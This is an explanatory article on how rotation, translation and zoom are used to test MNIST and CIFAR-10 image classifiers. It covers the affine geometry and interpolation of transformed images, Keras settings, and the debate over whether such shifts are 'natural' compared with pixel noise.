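# Rotation, translation and zoom as tests of image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10

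## Image classifiers, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and changes in the data

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Researchers usually build one by training a neural network on many labelled pictures, then test it on pictures not used in training. For many years they have used two public collections for this, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

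The test images normally come from the same source as the training images, so a good score is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on images that differ from both. Researchers therefore rotate, move or enlarge the test images and count the mistakes again.

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, tested a simple convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. The network had trained on ordinary MNIST digits and correctly labelled 99.22% of the 10,000 ordinary test digits. When the same digits were translated, or moved within the frame, its accuracy fell to 56.33%.

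Mu and Gilmer looked through their altered images to make sure that a person would still read the same digit. They also made each alteration strong enough to hurt modern networks, so the 56% shows that some harmless-looking move can greatly reduce a good classifier's accuracy, not that every move does. Smaller moves had little effect on a model of a different design in *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026). The model was 87.4% accurate on centred digits and lost little accuracy when the digits moved by one or two pixels. Beyond that, its accuracy fell smoothly.

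### What a classifier outputs

To a network, a picture is a list of numbers: one per pixel for a grey image, three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 of them and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The network turns this list into ten scores, one per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

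p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score for class i. The class with the largest p_i is the classifier's answer, and that largest value is its confidence. For example, if a digit gets a score of 5 for class 7, 2 for class 1 and 0 for each of the other eight classes, softmax gives about 91% for 7, 4.5% for 1 and 0.6% for each of the rest.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the picture resembles the training data. A photograph of a shoe, shrunk to 28 × 28 grey pixels, would also produce ten numbers that add up to one, and some digit would have the highest. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) start from this problem, observing that ordinary software often raises an error when it receives input of the wrong type, whereas machine learning systems "tend to fail silently".

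Test accuracy is the share of test images whose top class matches the correct label. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still uses this definition. With 10,000 test images, one standard error for an accuracy near 99% is about 0.09 percentage points. A fall from 99% to 56% is far too large to be explained by chance, but a gap between 99.2% and 99.3% could easily be due to chance.

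### The two datasets

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. The digits come from two collections of the US standards agency NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees wrote much more cleanly, so LeCun and colleagues used digits from both collections in the training set and in the test set. They also made sure that nobody's handwriting appears in both sets.

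For rotation, translation and zoom, the preparation of MNIST's images matters most. The dataset's creators shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 box without changing its proportions, then placed it in a 28 × 28 frame with its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, in the middle. Pixel values run from 0 for blank background to 255 for full ink.

As a result, position and size hardly vary across the training set. A network trained on MNIST gets no example of a 7 in the corner or at half size, so nothing in its training teaches it to handle one. Tilt varies only as much as it does in people's handwriting. Even the small shift from changing the centring method can affect error rates. LeCun and colleagues note that some older methods, such as nearest-neighbour matching, make fewer errors on digits centred by their bounding box instead of their centre of mass.

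Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The dataset is split into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. The photographs come from a much larger web collection called 80 million tiny images. That collection is no longer distributed, which UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry attributes to sensitive information that web images may contain.

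Paid students picked the CIFAR-10 images by hand, keeping photographs with one prominent object even if it was partly hidden or seen from an unusual angle. So position, size and viewpoint already vary far more in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST, though nearly every truck is presumably upright.

Both datasets are small by current standards, and MNIST is close to solved. LeCun and colleagues list error rates from 12% for a linear classifier in 1998 down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 convolutional networks in 2012. According to Mu and Gilmer, MNIST is still worth using because small datasets let researchers try out ideas quickly. It is also useful for controlled tests. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) used it to isolate one cause of sensitivity to small shifts without interference from the textures of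 natural photographs. Their main test used photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection.

Moving the digits can also make MNIST useful again for comparing designs. In *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers* (2026), a convolutional network reached 99.15% accuracy on ordinary MNIST and a plain network without filters reached 96.74%. Because that gap was too small to reveal much, the main comparison used digits shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels and placed at varying positions on a 32 × 32 canvas.

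### Distribution shift and covariate shift

The training data are pairs of an image x and its correct label y, drawn from a distribution p(x, y). This distribution factors as p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how likely each image is and p(y|x) is how likely each label is given that image. The data the classifier is later applied to come from a distribution q(x, y). A distribution shift is any difference between q and p.

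Covariate shift is the case where the images change but the correct label for a given image does not:

q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x)

Moving every 7 three pixels to the left is an example of covariate shift. Images that were rare under the training distribution p become common under the test distribution q, but the correct label for each is still 7. In label shift, q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y), so the mix of classes changes while each class looks the same as before, as in a batch of forms with an unusual number of zeros.

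Rotation can break the covariate shift assumption. A person reads a 6 rotated by 180 degrees as a 9, so the original label is no longer correct. Researchers who transform test images therefore need label preservation, meaning that a person would still give the transformed image its original label.

Researchers usually treat MNIST's training and test sets as random draws from one source, but Rabanser and colleagues' shift detectors flagged a difference between the original sets. Many of the most unusual images were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A statistical test on the pixels of the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference may be partly because separate groups of people wrote the training and test digits. Rabanser and colleagues also found that the shift did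 not harm their classifier.

### Corruptions, noise and adversarial examples

A corruption alters a test image by a fixed procedure that does not depend on the model being tested. MNIST-C has 15 corruptions, including blur, fog, extra brightness, rotation, translation, scaling and shear (a slant). Pixel noise, one of the simplest corruptions, adds a random number to each pixel. The numbers are usually drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, whose standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.

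To measure how much an alteration changed an image, researchers often compute a pixel distance between the original x and the altered x′. Two versions are common:

- ℓ2 = √Σ(x_i − x′_i)², the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values.
- ℓ∞ = max |x_i − x′_i|, the largest change to any single pixel.

These distances are large even for small movements. For example, an image with pixel values from 0 to 1 might show a vertical stroke two pixels wide and twenty tall, in full ink on a blank background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the right removes the ink from twenty pixels and adds it to twenty others, so ℓ∞ is 1, the largest value possible, and ℓ2 is √40, about 6.3. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ of 0.1 and an ℓ2 of 2.8. The move is the larger change by both measures, though it hardly matters to a person.

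An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a particular model err, usually within a small pixel distance. One way to make them is the fast gradient sign method, which Rabanser and colleagues included among their shifts. It works out, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering the value would increase the model's error, and then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. Adversarial training puts such inputs, with their correct labels, into the training itself. In its usual form the aim is to find weights θ that minimise the average of

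max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

where δ is the alteration and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

This protection can be narrow. Mu and Gilmer tested three adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C and found them 2.1 to 2.4 times as prone to error as the ordinary one, although earlier work had found that adversarial training helps on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to MNIST's pixels, most of which are near 0 or 1, so a network can remove small pixel changes by thresholding every value at about 0.5. Thresholding doesn't give general robustness, which is a good reason to be careful about applying MNIST results to photographs.

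### Invariance and data augmentation

A model f is invariant to a transformation g if f(g(x)) = f(x), meaning the output stays the same when g changes the input. It is equivariant to g if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), meaning the output changes in the same way as the input. Convolution is equivariant to translation, so when a digit moves to the right, the filter responses also move to the right.

Convolutional networks mostly lack the invariance to translation that people often credit them with. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained seven networks on objects at one spot on a large canvas and tested them on the same objects everywhere else. Without earlier training on other images, only DenseNet-121 consistently kept a high accuracy on most of the datasets. All seven did better after earlier training on ImageNet, which suggests that networks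 can learn invariance from data.

Classifiers are commonly taught to handle image transformations through data augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the training images. The MNIST page lists an error of 0.95% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, without augmentation and 0.8% after training with random shifts, scaling, skewing and compression. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky reports a baseline error of 18% without augmentation and 11% with it.

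Those gains, however, concern ordinary test images. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured sensitivity to movement directly. It used MNIST digits in a 40 × 40 black frame, with random moves of one to ten pixels along each axis, and compared networks trained on centred digits with the same networks trained on augmented data. Augmentation made the networks much less sensitive to translation, although all of them had test accuracies between 98% and 99%.

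### Where tests with transformed digits came from

Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*, wanted problems harder than MNIST but simpler than real scenes. One of their new datasets was mnist-rot, in which each digit is rotated by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. It has 10,000 training images, 2,000 validation images (for choosing a model's settings) and 50,000 test images. A support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, had an error rate of 3.03% on upright digits and 10.38% on rotated ones. A neural network with one hidden layer had error rates of 4.69% and 17.62%. Some of the error on rotated digits is probably unavoidable, since certain sixes and nines are impossible to tell apart when rotated.

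Larochelle and colleagues rotated both the training and test digits, so mnist-rot is a harder task than MNIST but has no distribution shift between training and test. It is still in use, and *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* includes it as a test of robustness to rotation.

Rabanser and colleagues applied random combinations of rotation, translation and zoom to some or all of the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and left the training images unchanged. They called these "more natural shifts to images", presumably in comparison with Gaussian noise, which comes just before them in their list of shifts.

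Anyone who tests a classifier with rotation, translation and zoom has to explain why these transformations should stand in for the changes that real data go through. They also have to decide how strong the transformations can be before the test becomes unfair, and what a fall in accuracy or an alarm from a shift detector shows about the classifier.

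## How an image is rotated, moved and zoomed

To rotate, move or zoom an image, a program first uses a short formula to work out where each point goes, then gives every pixel of the new image a value. The second step involves choices that can also affect a classifier's accuracy, such as what to put in the corners that a rotation leaves empty.

### The affine formula

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested classifiers on images that they had rotated and translated. They put the origin at the centre of the image, rotated it by an angle θ, and then moved the result by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. A point at (u, v) goes to

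(u′, v′) = R (u, v) + (δu, δv)

where R is the 2×2 rotation matrix with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Written out, this is

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, extended this to zoom and shear. The new parameters are a horizontal scale s_u, a vertical scale s_v and a shear (slant) angle φ:

u′ = s_u cos θ · u − s_v sin(θ + φ) · v + δu
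v′ = s_u sin θ · u + s_v cos(θ + φ) · v + δv

When both scales are 1 and φ is 0, this reduces to Engstrom and colleagues' formula. Any map of this form is affine. It has six free parameters and keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel.

The formula works as expected only if the origin is at the centre of the image. Many programs count pixels from a corner, and rotating about a corner also shifts the image. For a 28 × 28 image of a digit, a 50° rotation about the corner moves the centre by almost 17 pixels. Barbany Mayor therefore keeps the central pixel fixed.

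The order of the steps also affects where the digit ends up. Engstrom and colleagues rotate first and translate second, whereas Barbany Mayor translates first and rotates last. For example, if an image is rotated by 30° and then moved 3 pixels to the right, the centre of the digit ends up 3 pixels to the right. If the image is moved first, the rotation also shifts the centre, which ends up 2.6 pixels to the right and 1.5 pixels up or down, depending on the direction of rotation.

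### How far a point moves

A translation moves every point by the same distance, but a rotation moves the outer points furthest. Suppose a point lies at distance r from the centre. Its old position, its new position and the centre form a triangle with two sides of length r and an angle θ between them. Cutting the triangle in half gives the distance moved:

d = 2r sin(θ/2)

The midpoint of an edge of an MNIST image is r = 14 pixels from the centre. A 10° rotation moves it 2.4 pixels, a 30° rotation 7.2 and a 40° rotation 9.6. Zooming by a factor s moves a point r|s − 1| pixels straight towards or away from the centre, so enlarging the image by 10% moves the midpoint 1.4 pixels.

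The corners are further out, at r = 19.8. In coordinates measured from the centre, a 30° rotation moves the corner (14, 14) to (5.1, 19.1). The frame ends at 14, so this corner is five pixels outside it. The other three corners also leave the frame, and in total the rotation pushes 15.5% of a square picture out of its frame.

Rotation mostly leaves MNIST digits uncropped because they fit in a 20 × 20 box. Even if a digit had ink in the corner of a centred box, a 30° rotation would move that ink to 13.7 pixels from the centre along one axis, just inside the frame's edge at 14. CIFAR-10 photographs fill their frames, so every rotation that isn't a multiple of 90° cuts off part of the image.

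### From the formula to pixel values

Sending each pixel of the original image to its new position leaves holes. If a program doubles the size of an image this way, columns 0, 1 and 2 land in columns 0, 2 and 4, and nothing lands in columns 1 and 3. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) gives this as its reason for working backwards, from each pixel of the new image to its position in the original.

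In the backward method, the program calculates where in the original image each pixel of the new image came from. The Python library SciPy calls this "pull" resampling, and its documentation says that a forward matrix must be inverted first. A zoom factor therefore has the opposite effect in a backward matrix, where a factor of 0.5 makes the object twice as large. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) describes this effect as cropping, since the new image draws on a smaller area of the original. The paper is about a network component that learns to straighten its own input, and Engstrom and colleagues used an implementation of that component to transform their test images.

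The source position usually falls between pixels. The standard remedy is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. For a source position (x, y), Jaderberg and colleagues give the new value as

V = Σ U(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |x − m|) · max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

where U(m, n) is the value of the original pixel in column m and row n. Every pixel a full step or more away in either direction gets a weight of zero. A cheaper alternative copies the single nearest pixel.

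As an example, suppose a program rotates an MNIST digit by 30° and then moves it 3 pixels to the right. The frame runs from −14 to 14, so the pixel centres lie at −13.5, −12.5 and so on up to 13.5. To fill the new pixel at (13.5, 0.5), the program does the following:

1. It undoes the move by subtracting 3 from the horizontal position, which gives (10.5, 0.5).
2. It undoes the rotation by turning this point back by 30°, which gives (9.34, −4.82).
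3. It finds the four original pixels around that position, in columns 8.5 and 9.5 and rows −5.5 and −4.5.
4. It weights them by closeness. Column 9.5 gets 0.84 and column 8.5 gets 0.16, and the rows get 0.68 and 0.32.

At the edge of a stroke, where column 9.5 has full ink (255) and column 8.5 is blank background, the new pixel's value is 0.84 × 255, or about 215.

For the new corner pixel at (13.5, 13.5), the same steps give a source position of (15.8, 6.4), which is outside the original image. There are no pixels there to average, so the program has to fill in a value. Engstrom and colleagues used black. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.preprocessing.image.ImageDataGenerator*, the image generator in the neural network library Keras, can use a constant value, repeat the nearest edge pixel, reflect the image at its border, or wrap round to the opposite side.

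### Blur, cropping and borders

Filling and averaging aren't part of the geometry, but they change the image the classifier receives. Interpolation can blur the image. For example, if a vertical stroke one pixel wide moves sideways by half a pixel, it becomes two columns of half-strength grey. Moving by a whole number of pixels causes no blur. Engstrom and colleagues tried five equally spaced translations along each axis, from 3 pixels one way to 3 pixels the other, so their set includes moves of 1.5 pixels, which blur the image as much as any translation can. A program that interpolates after each of several transformations blurs the image repeatedly. Combining the formulas first and sampling once avoids this.

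Bilinear interpolation computes each new pixel from only four original pixels, so when an image shrinks to less than half its size, some original pixels contribute nothing to the new image, and a thin pen stroke could come out broken. Jaderberg and colleagues warn of this kind of distortion, known as aliasing.

Cropping and borders are a more serious problem with photographs. A classifier might fail on a rotated CIFAR-10 image because the rotation cut off part of the object, or because the classifier had never seen black triangles in the corners. To test the cropping explanation, Engstrom and colleagues placed each photograph on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it left the frame, and trained their models on these padded images.

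The canvas helped a little. With one random rotation and translation per image, up to 30° and 3 pixels, the standard CIFAR-10 model was 60.9% accurate without the canvas and 70.2% with it, compared with about 92% on untouched images in both cases. Worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the model gets it right under every transformation tried, was 2.8% without the canvas and 6.6% with it. A second model, trained without the usual random cropping of training images, did no better with the canvas than without it. Cropping caused by the transformations therefore explains at most about a third of the accuracy lost when they are random. The canvas doesn't remove the blur, however, and a rotated photograph still has a tilted border, which the standard model had never seen in training.

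In a second check, Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty pixels with a mirror image of the photograph instead of black. They also trained models on randomly rotated and translated photographs with one kind of fill and tested them on photographs with the other. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | Random, black fill | Random, mirrored fill | Worst case, black fill | Worst case, mirrored fill |
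|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.8 | 66.4 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Transformed, black fill | 91.1 | 87.7 | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Transformed, mirrored fill | 88.4 | 91.1 | 41.5 | 54.0 |
| Transformed, both fills | 91.0 | 91.3 | 57.0 | 52.6 |

When training and test images use different fills, accuracy drops by about 3 percentage points under random transformations and by 12 to 19 points in the worst case. The models must therefore have learned, in part, what the border looks like in the transformed training images. Mixing the two fills during training recovers most of the difference. The standard model with black fill has a worst-case accuracy of 8.1% here and 2.8% in the main experiment, so it is safer to compare worst-case numbers within the table than with results from elsewhere.

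The choice of fill matters much less on MNIST. Barbany Mayor points out that black padding suits the dataset because the background is black, and repeating the nearest edge pixel usually gives black too.

### Zooming in, zooming out and zoom blur

Test images normally keep their size in pixels, so zooming in loses the outer part of the picture and zooming out leaves an empty border to fill. Enlarging a photograph by a factor of 1.25 keeps only 64% of its area, and shrinking it to half its width and height leaves three quarters of the frame empty. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) used scale factors from 0.5 to 1.25 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and stopped at 1.25 because larger factors tend to push important parts of the object out of view. Larger factors would be possible on MNIST, because a centred digit only reaches the edge of the frame at a factor of 1.4.

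Zoom blur is a separate corruption from zoom. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes it as the effect of a camera moving rapidly towards an object. Mu and Gilmer, who released a version for MNIST alongside MNIST-C, describe it as a lens increasing its focal length during the exposure. The usual method averages copies of the image, each enlarged slightly more than the last. The code that enlarges each copy, which YAMLE reproduces, interpolates linearly and trims the extra pixels. The object stays roughly the same size but has streaks running outwards from the centre.

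A network that copes with the smearing in zoom blur may still fail on a sharp object at an unfamiliar size. Zoom blur is one of the 15 corruption types in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main benchmark, ImageNet-C, and none of the other 14 is a rotation, a translation or a plain zoom. Those three appear in their companion set, ImageNet-P, as sequences of small steps. In the translation sequences, for example, the photograph moves one pixel to the left in each frame.

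### Fixed settings and random ranges

"Rotated by 40 degrees" can mean that every test image turns by exactly 40°, or that each image turns by its own random angle up to 40°. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, rotated and translated MNIST digits in increasing steps, so they could plot accuracy against the size of the rotation or translation. Random angles give a single accuracy averaged over many sizes of rotation, including very small ones.

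Keras's image generator transforms images by random amounts within set ranges. Its documentation describes rotation_range only as a "degree range for random rotations", but the code, in the copy published as NetApp's *image data generator* (2021), draws the angle uniformly between −rotation_range and +rotation_range. At a setting of 40, a quarter of the images turn by less than 10° in either direction, and the midpoint of an MNIST image's edge moves 4.8 pixels on average, half as far as under a fixed 40° rotation. To rotate by a fixed angle, Keras has a separate function, TensorFlow's *tf.keras.preprocessing.image.apply_affine_transform*.

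A zoom_range of 0.4 makes the generator draw factors between 0.6 and 1.4, so it both enlarges and shrinks images. It draws the horizontal and vertical factors separately, so in about half of the images one direction stretches while the other shrinks. This changes the object's proportions, which moving a camera closer would not do. A later copy of the Keras code, hosted on Gemfury, imports SciPy's image routines. Under SciPy's backward convention, a factor of 0.6 enlarges the picture 1.67 times, while 1.4 shrinks it to 71% of its size.

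Rabanser and colleagues built their experiments with Keras and list their zoom settings, up to 0.4, as "zoom-in percentages". If they passed these numbers directly to zoom_range, many of their images were zoomed out or squashed. Setting zoom_range to a lower and an upper limit, instead of a single number, makes it possible to only enlarge images.

A smaller problem with translation is that the generator interprets width_shift_range differently depending on its value and type. It reads a value below 1 as a fraction of the image width, so 0.1 allows shifts of up to 2.8 pixels on MNIST. The integer 2 allows only shifts of −1, 0 or 1 pixels, none of which blur the image. The floating-point number 2.0 allows any fractional shift of up to two pixels, and nearly all of these blur it.

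The fill rule also depends on which function a researcher calls. The generator repeats the nearest edge pixel by default, while TensorFlow's newer function *tf.keras.ops.image.affine_transform* fills with black. The same rotation of a CIFAR-10 photograph can therefore produce smeared edges with the generator and black corners with the newer function.

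## Why these changes are called more natural than pixel noise

Rabanser and colleagues call their rotations, translations and zooms "more natural" but don't give a reason. Engstrom and colleagues do, and Mu and Gilmer add some of their own. Put together, the argument makes four claims:

1. These changes happen in ordinary use, because people don't always hold a camera level or put the object in the middle.
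2. They leave the correct label unchanged.
3. They look small to a person, although the pixel distance is large.
4. Nobody designs them to fool a particular model.

Some of the reasons given for calling rotation natural apply to pixel noise at least as well, so they don't show that rotation is more natural than noise.

### Whether they happen in ordinary use

Engstrom and colleagues point out that real objects are often off-centre, and that rotations and translations occur throughout computer vision. Rotating an image of a handwritten digit by 10° also turns the digit exactly as turning the paper by 10° under a camera would. Even within MNIST, the training and test sixes differ slightly in slant.

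Any system that scales and centres handwritten digits as LeCun and colleagues did for MNIST removes translation and zoom, but not rotation, before the classifier receives the image. A translated MNIST digit therefore represents a software fault, such as a missing centring step. Such faults surely happen, but they are a narrower reason for the test than the fact that objects are often off-centre.

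CIFAR-10 photographs already vary in position and size, but they show three-dimensional objects. Rotating the image copies the effect of tilting the camera. If a car turns round instead, the camera records its other side, which moving the pixels of the original image cannot produce. Photographs of objects on a turntable, which Rabanser and colleagues also used, are closer to this kind of change. So is ObjectNet, a test set of photographed objects. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) describes these objects as randomly rotated or photographed with varied backgrounds and viewpoints.

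How unusual a rotated photograph is also depends on its subject. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, trained a classifier to tell untouched images from images turned by a random multiple of 90°. On microscope slides of tissue it scored 50.2%, about the same as guessing, so the turned slides looked just like the originals. On photographs of aircraft it scored 87.6%. That is about as high as possible, because a quarter of the "turned" images are turned by 0° and even a perfect classifier would average 87.5%. Rotation is natural for tissue slides, but sideways aircraft hardly ever occur in that collection. A tilt of 5° would presumably be much harder to spot.

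Noise also occurs in ordinary use. Mu and Gilmer group shot noise and impulse noise with rotation, translation and scaling as things that can happen to a camera setup. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) uses "natural noise" for noise from damaged sensors and the environment, and calls it unavoidable. Rotation is therefore worth testing because it occurs in everyday use, but that is a poor reason to prefer it to mild noise.

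### Whether the label survives

Engstrom and colleagues allowed at most 30° of rotation and 3 pixels of translation, to keep the images visually similar to the originals. A 3-pixel move keeps an MNIST digit fully in the frame, because a centred digit has about four pixels to spare on each side. Mu and Gilmer found that a person could easily read most of the MNIST-C digits that their network got wrong, though a person might also misread some of them.

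Large rotations are harder to defend as natural, even well short of the 180° that turns a 6 into a 9. A 6 turned 90° clockwise looks the same as a 9 turned 90° anticlockwise, so a 6 on its side has no correct label unless the reader knows which way it was turned. The largest rotation in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments is 90°. If the program draws angles evenly between −90° and 90°, about one in nine of the sixes and nines is turned to within 10° of 90° in either direction.

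Hölzl and colleagues treat in-plane rotation as an exact symmetry of an image's meaning, since the rotated picture still shows the same object. That is reasonable for most photographs, such as one of a truck, but a digit is a symbol whose meaning depends partly on which way up it is.

Translation can also push part of a digit out of the frame. Rabanser and colleagues' largest translation is 40% of the image width, or 11.2 pixels on MNIST. Moving a digit up by that much cuts off about seven of its 20 rows. A 9 would lose most of its loop, and a person might well read the rest as a 1. If the program draws shifts uniformly up to the limit, about 64% of vertical shifts exceed the four-pixel margin and cut off part of a full-height digit. On CIFAR-10, the largest shift along both axes leaves only 36% of the photograph.

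At settings like these, a fall in accuracy reflects both classifier errors and images that no longer have a clear label. This is less of a problem with pixel noise, which will hide a digit if there is enough of it but is very unlikely to turn a 6 into a 9.

### Small to a person, large in pixels

If a white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall moves one pixel sideways on a black 28 × 28 image, 40 pixels switch between black and white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1.

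Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes all 784 pixels, and its typical ℓ2 distance is √(784σ²) = 28σ. To match the moved line's distance of 6.3, σ has to be about 0.23, or 58 on the 0–255 scale. That much noise makes the whole picture grainy, whereas most people would notice the moved line only by comparing the two images side by side. If the program cuts off values below 0 and above 1, half of the noise disappears, and σ has to be about 0.32.

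Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, for an ℓ2 distance of √20, or about 4.5. Measured by pixel distance, erasing the line is a smaller change than moving it by one pixel, and moving it by ten pixels is as large a change as moving it by one.

Adversarial tests usually allow far smaller changes to each pixel. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used attacks that change no pixel by more than 2/255. Moving the line changes 40 pixels by more than 100 times that amount. A model that withstands every such attack may never have had to handle an image shifted by one pixel.

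Engstrom and colleagues rightly conclude that a small pixel distance is enough to make two images look alike but isn't necessary. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes a human study by Xiao and colleagues, in which images altered by moving pixels looked more like the originals than images altered by two standard pixel-value attacks. However, the pixel movements were slight, uneven bends chosen to fool a network, so the study doesn't show how people see a plain rotation or ordinary Gaussian noise.

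A small rotation, translation or zoom can leave an image looking much the same to a person even when it changes many pixel values by a large amount. This is the clearest difference between these changes and pixel noise, but it holds only while they are small, since a photograph turned by 90° is easy to tell from the original. It also doesn't show how often such changes happen. It does show that pixel distance is a bad measure of how different two images look, which is a good reason to test classifiers on more than pixel noise.

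### Not aimed at a particular model

Random rotations don't depend on the classifier, unlike perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method. This distinguishes random rotations from adversarial examples but not from Gaussian noise, which doesn't depend on the classifier either.

A 20° rotation might happen by accident, but it can also be chosen because it makes the model fail. Tests of worst-case accuracy choose rotations and translations this way. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the failures matter even without an attacker, because a few random tries are often enough to find one.

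### How MNIST-C chose its corruptions

Mu and Gilmer began with 31 corruptions from earlier work and kept 15, using four principles:

- Non-triviality: each corruption should lower the accuracy of various models.
- Semantic invariance: a person should still see the original digit.
- Realism: a model could plausibly meet the corruption outside the laboratory, without an attacker.
- Breadth: the set should cover many kinds of change, without near-duplicates in how the images look or in how models fail on them.

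To meet the principles of non-triviality and semantic invariance, a corruption must be strong enough to hurt a network's accuracy but weak enough to leave the digit readable. Non-triviality can also conflict with realism. A 2° tilt is about as realistic as a corruption can be, but it would fail non-triviality if networks handled it easily. Mu and Gilmer tuned the corruptions' strength to hurt modern convolutional networks and chose the final 15 partly by studying how such networks behaved, so MNIST-C is aimed at that family of models, though not at any one model.

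The realism principle is fairly loose. It covers camera problems and fog, but also zigzag lines drawn across the digit and a version that keeps only the digit's outlines. Mu and Gilmer class the outline version as a physical modification, but translation seems much more plausible.

### Two meanings of "natural"

So far, "natural" has meant roughly "could easily happen". Huang and colleagues use the word this way when they classify rotation and translation as attacks by "natural transformations".

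Taori and colleagues use "natural" differently. They call a distribution shift natural only if the test images are unmodified, for instance because someone collected a new set of photographs. Changing existing images to test robustness produces a synthetic shift, and they name spatial transformations as an example. Under this definition, rotating a photograph with software is synthetic, even if the pixels nearly match those of a photograph taken with a tilted phone, which would be natural.

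This definition depends on where an image comes from, and it has odd consequences of its own. Taori and colleagues include ImageNet-A among their natural shifts. Its images are natural by origin because they are downloaded photographs, but the dataset includes only those that one particular network, a ResNet-50, misclassified.

Some papers use both meanings of "natural". In *LaF*, a paper on choosing between ready-made networks without labelled data, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) class computed corruptions as an artificial shift, but they call the same corruptions "15 types of natural corruption" when describing their experiments. Laugros and colleagues distinguish natural from synthetic changes and, like Taori and colleagues, count rotations and translations as synthetic.

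Rabanser and colleagues' rotated digits can be "more natural" than noise and still be synthetic. The disagreement over words matters in practice because it bears on whether a model that performs well on computed changes also performs well on newly collected photographs.

### Whether robustness carries over to collected photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They first separated robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new photographs, but it also lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To allow for this, they fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard test. A model's effective robustness is how far it beats that prediction:

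ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one.

They then tested whether models with high effective robustness to computed corruptions also had it on collected images. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. On ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints, the correlation for corruptions was −0.01, and on two sets of video frames it was 0.61 and 0.52. Most methods for making models robust gave no benefit on the collected images. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied data.

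This result is only indirect evidence about rotation, translation and zoom. The comparison counts 38 corruptions, but only 20 are distinct, most of them in two file versions, and none is a rotation, a translation or a plain zoom. The nearest are zoom blur and an elastic distortion. Taori and colleagues say that their result concerns averages over many corruptions and that a particular one might still predict behaviour on real data, although none of those they tried did so consistently. They also didn't want the paper to become an argument for giving up research on synthetic changes.

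Laugros and colleagues replied that the choice of corruptions matters. They grouped 40 corruptions by whether training on one also protects a network against another. This produced six groups, one of which consisted of spatial transformations. Across 21 models, robustness to two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different groups. A model's robustness to noise is therefore a poor guide to its robustness to rotation, which is perhaps the best practical reason to test both.

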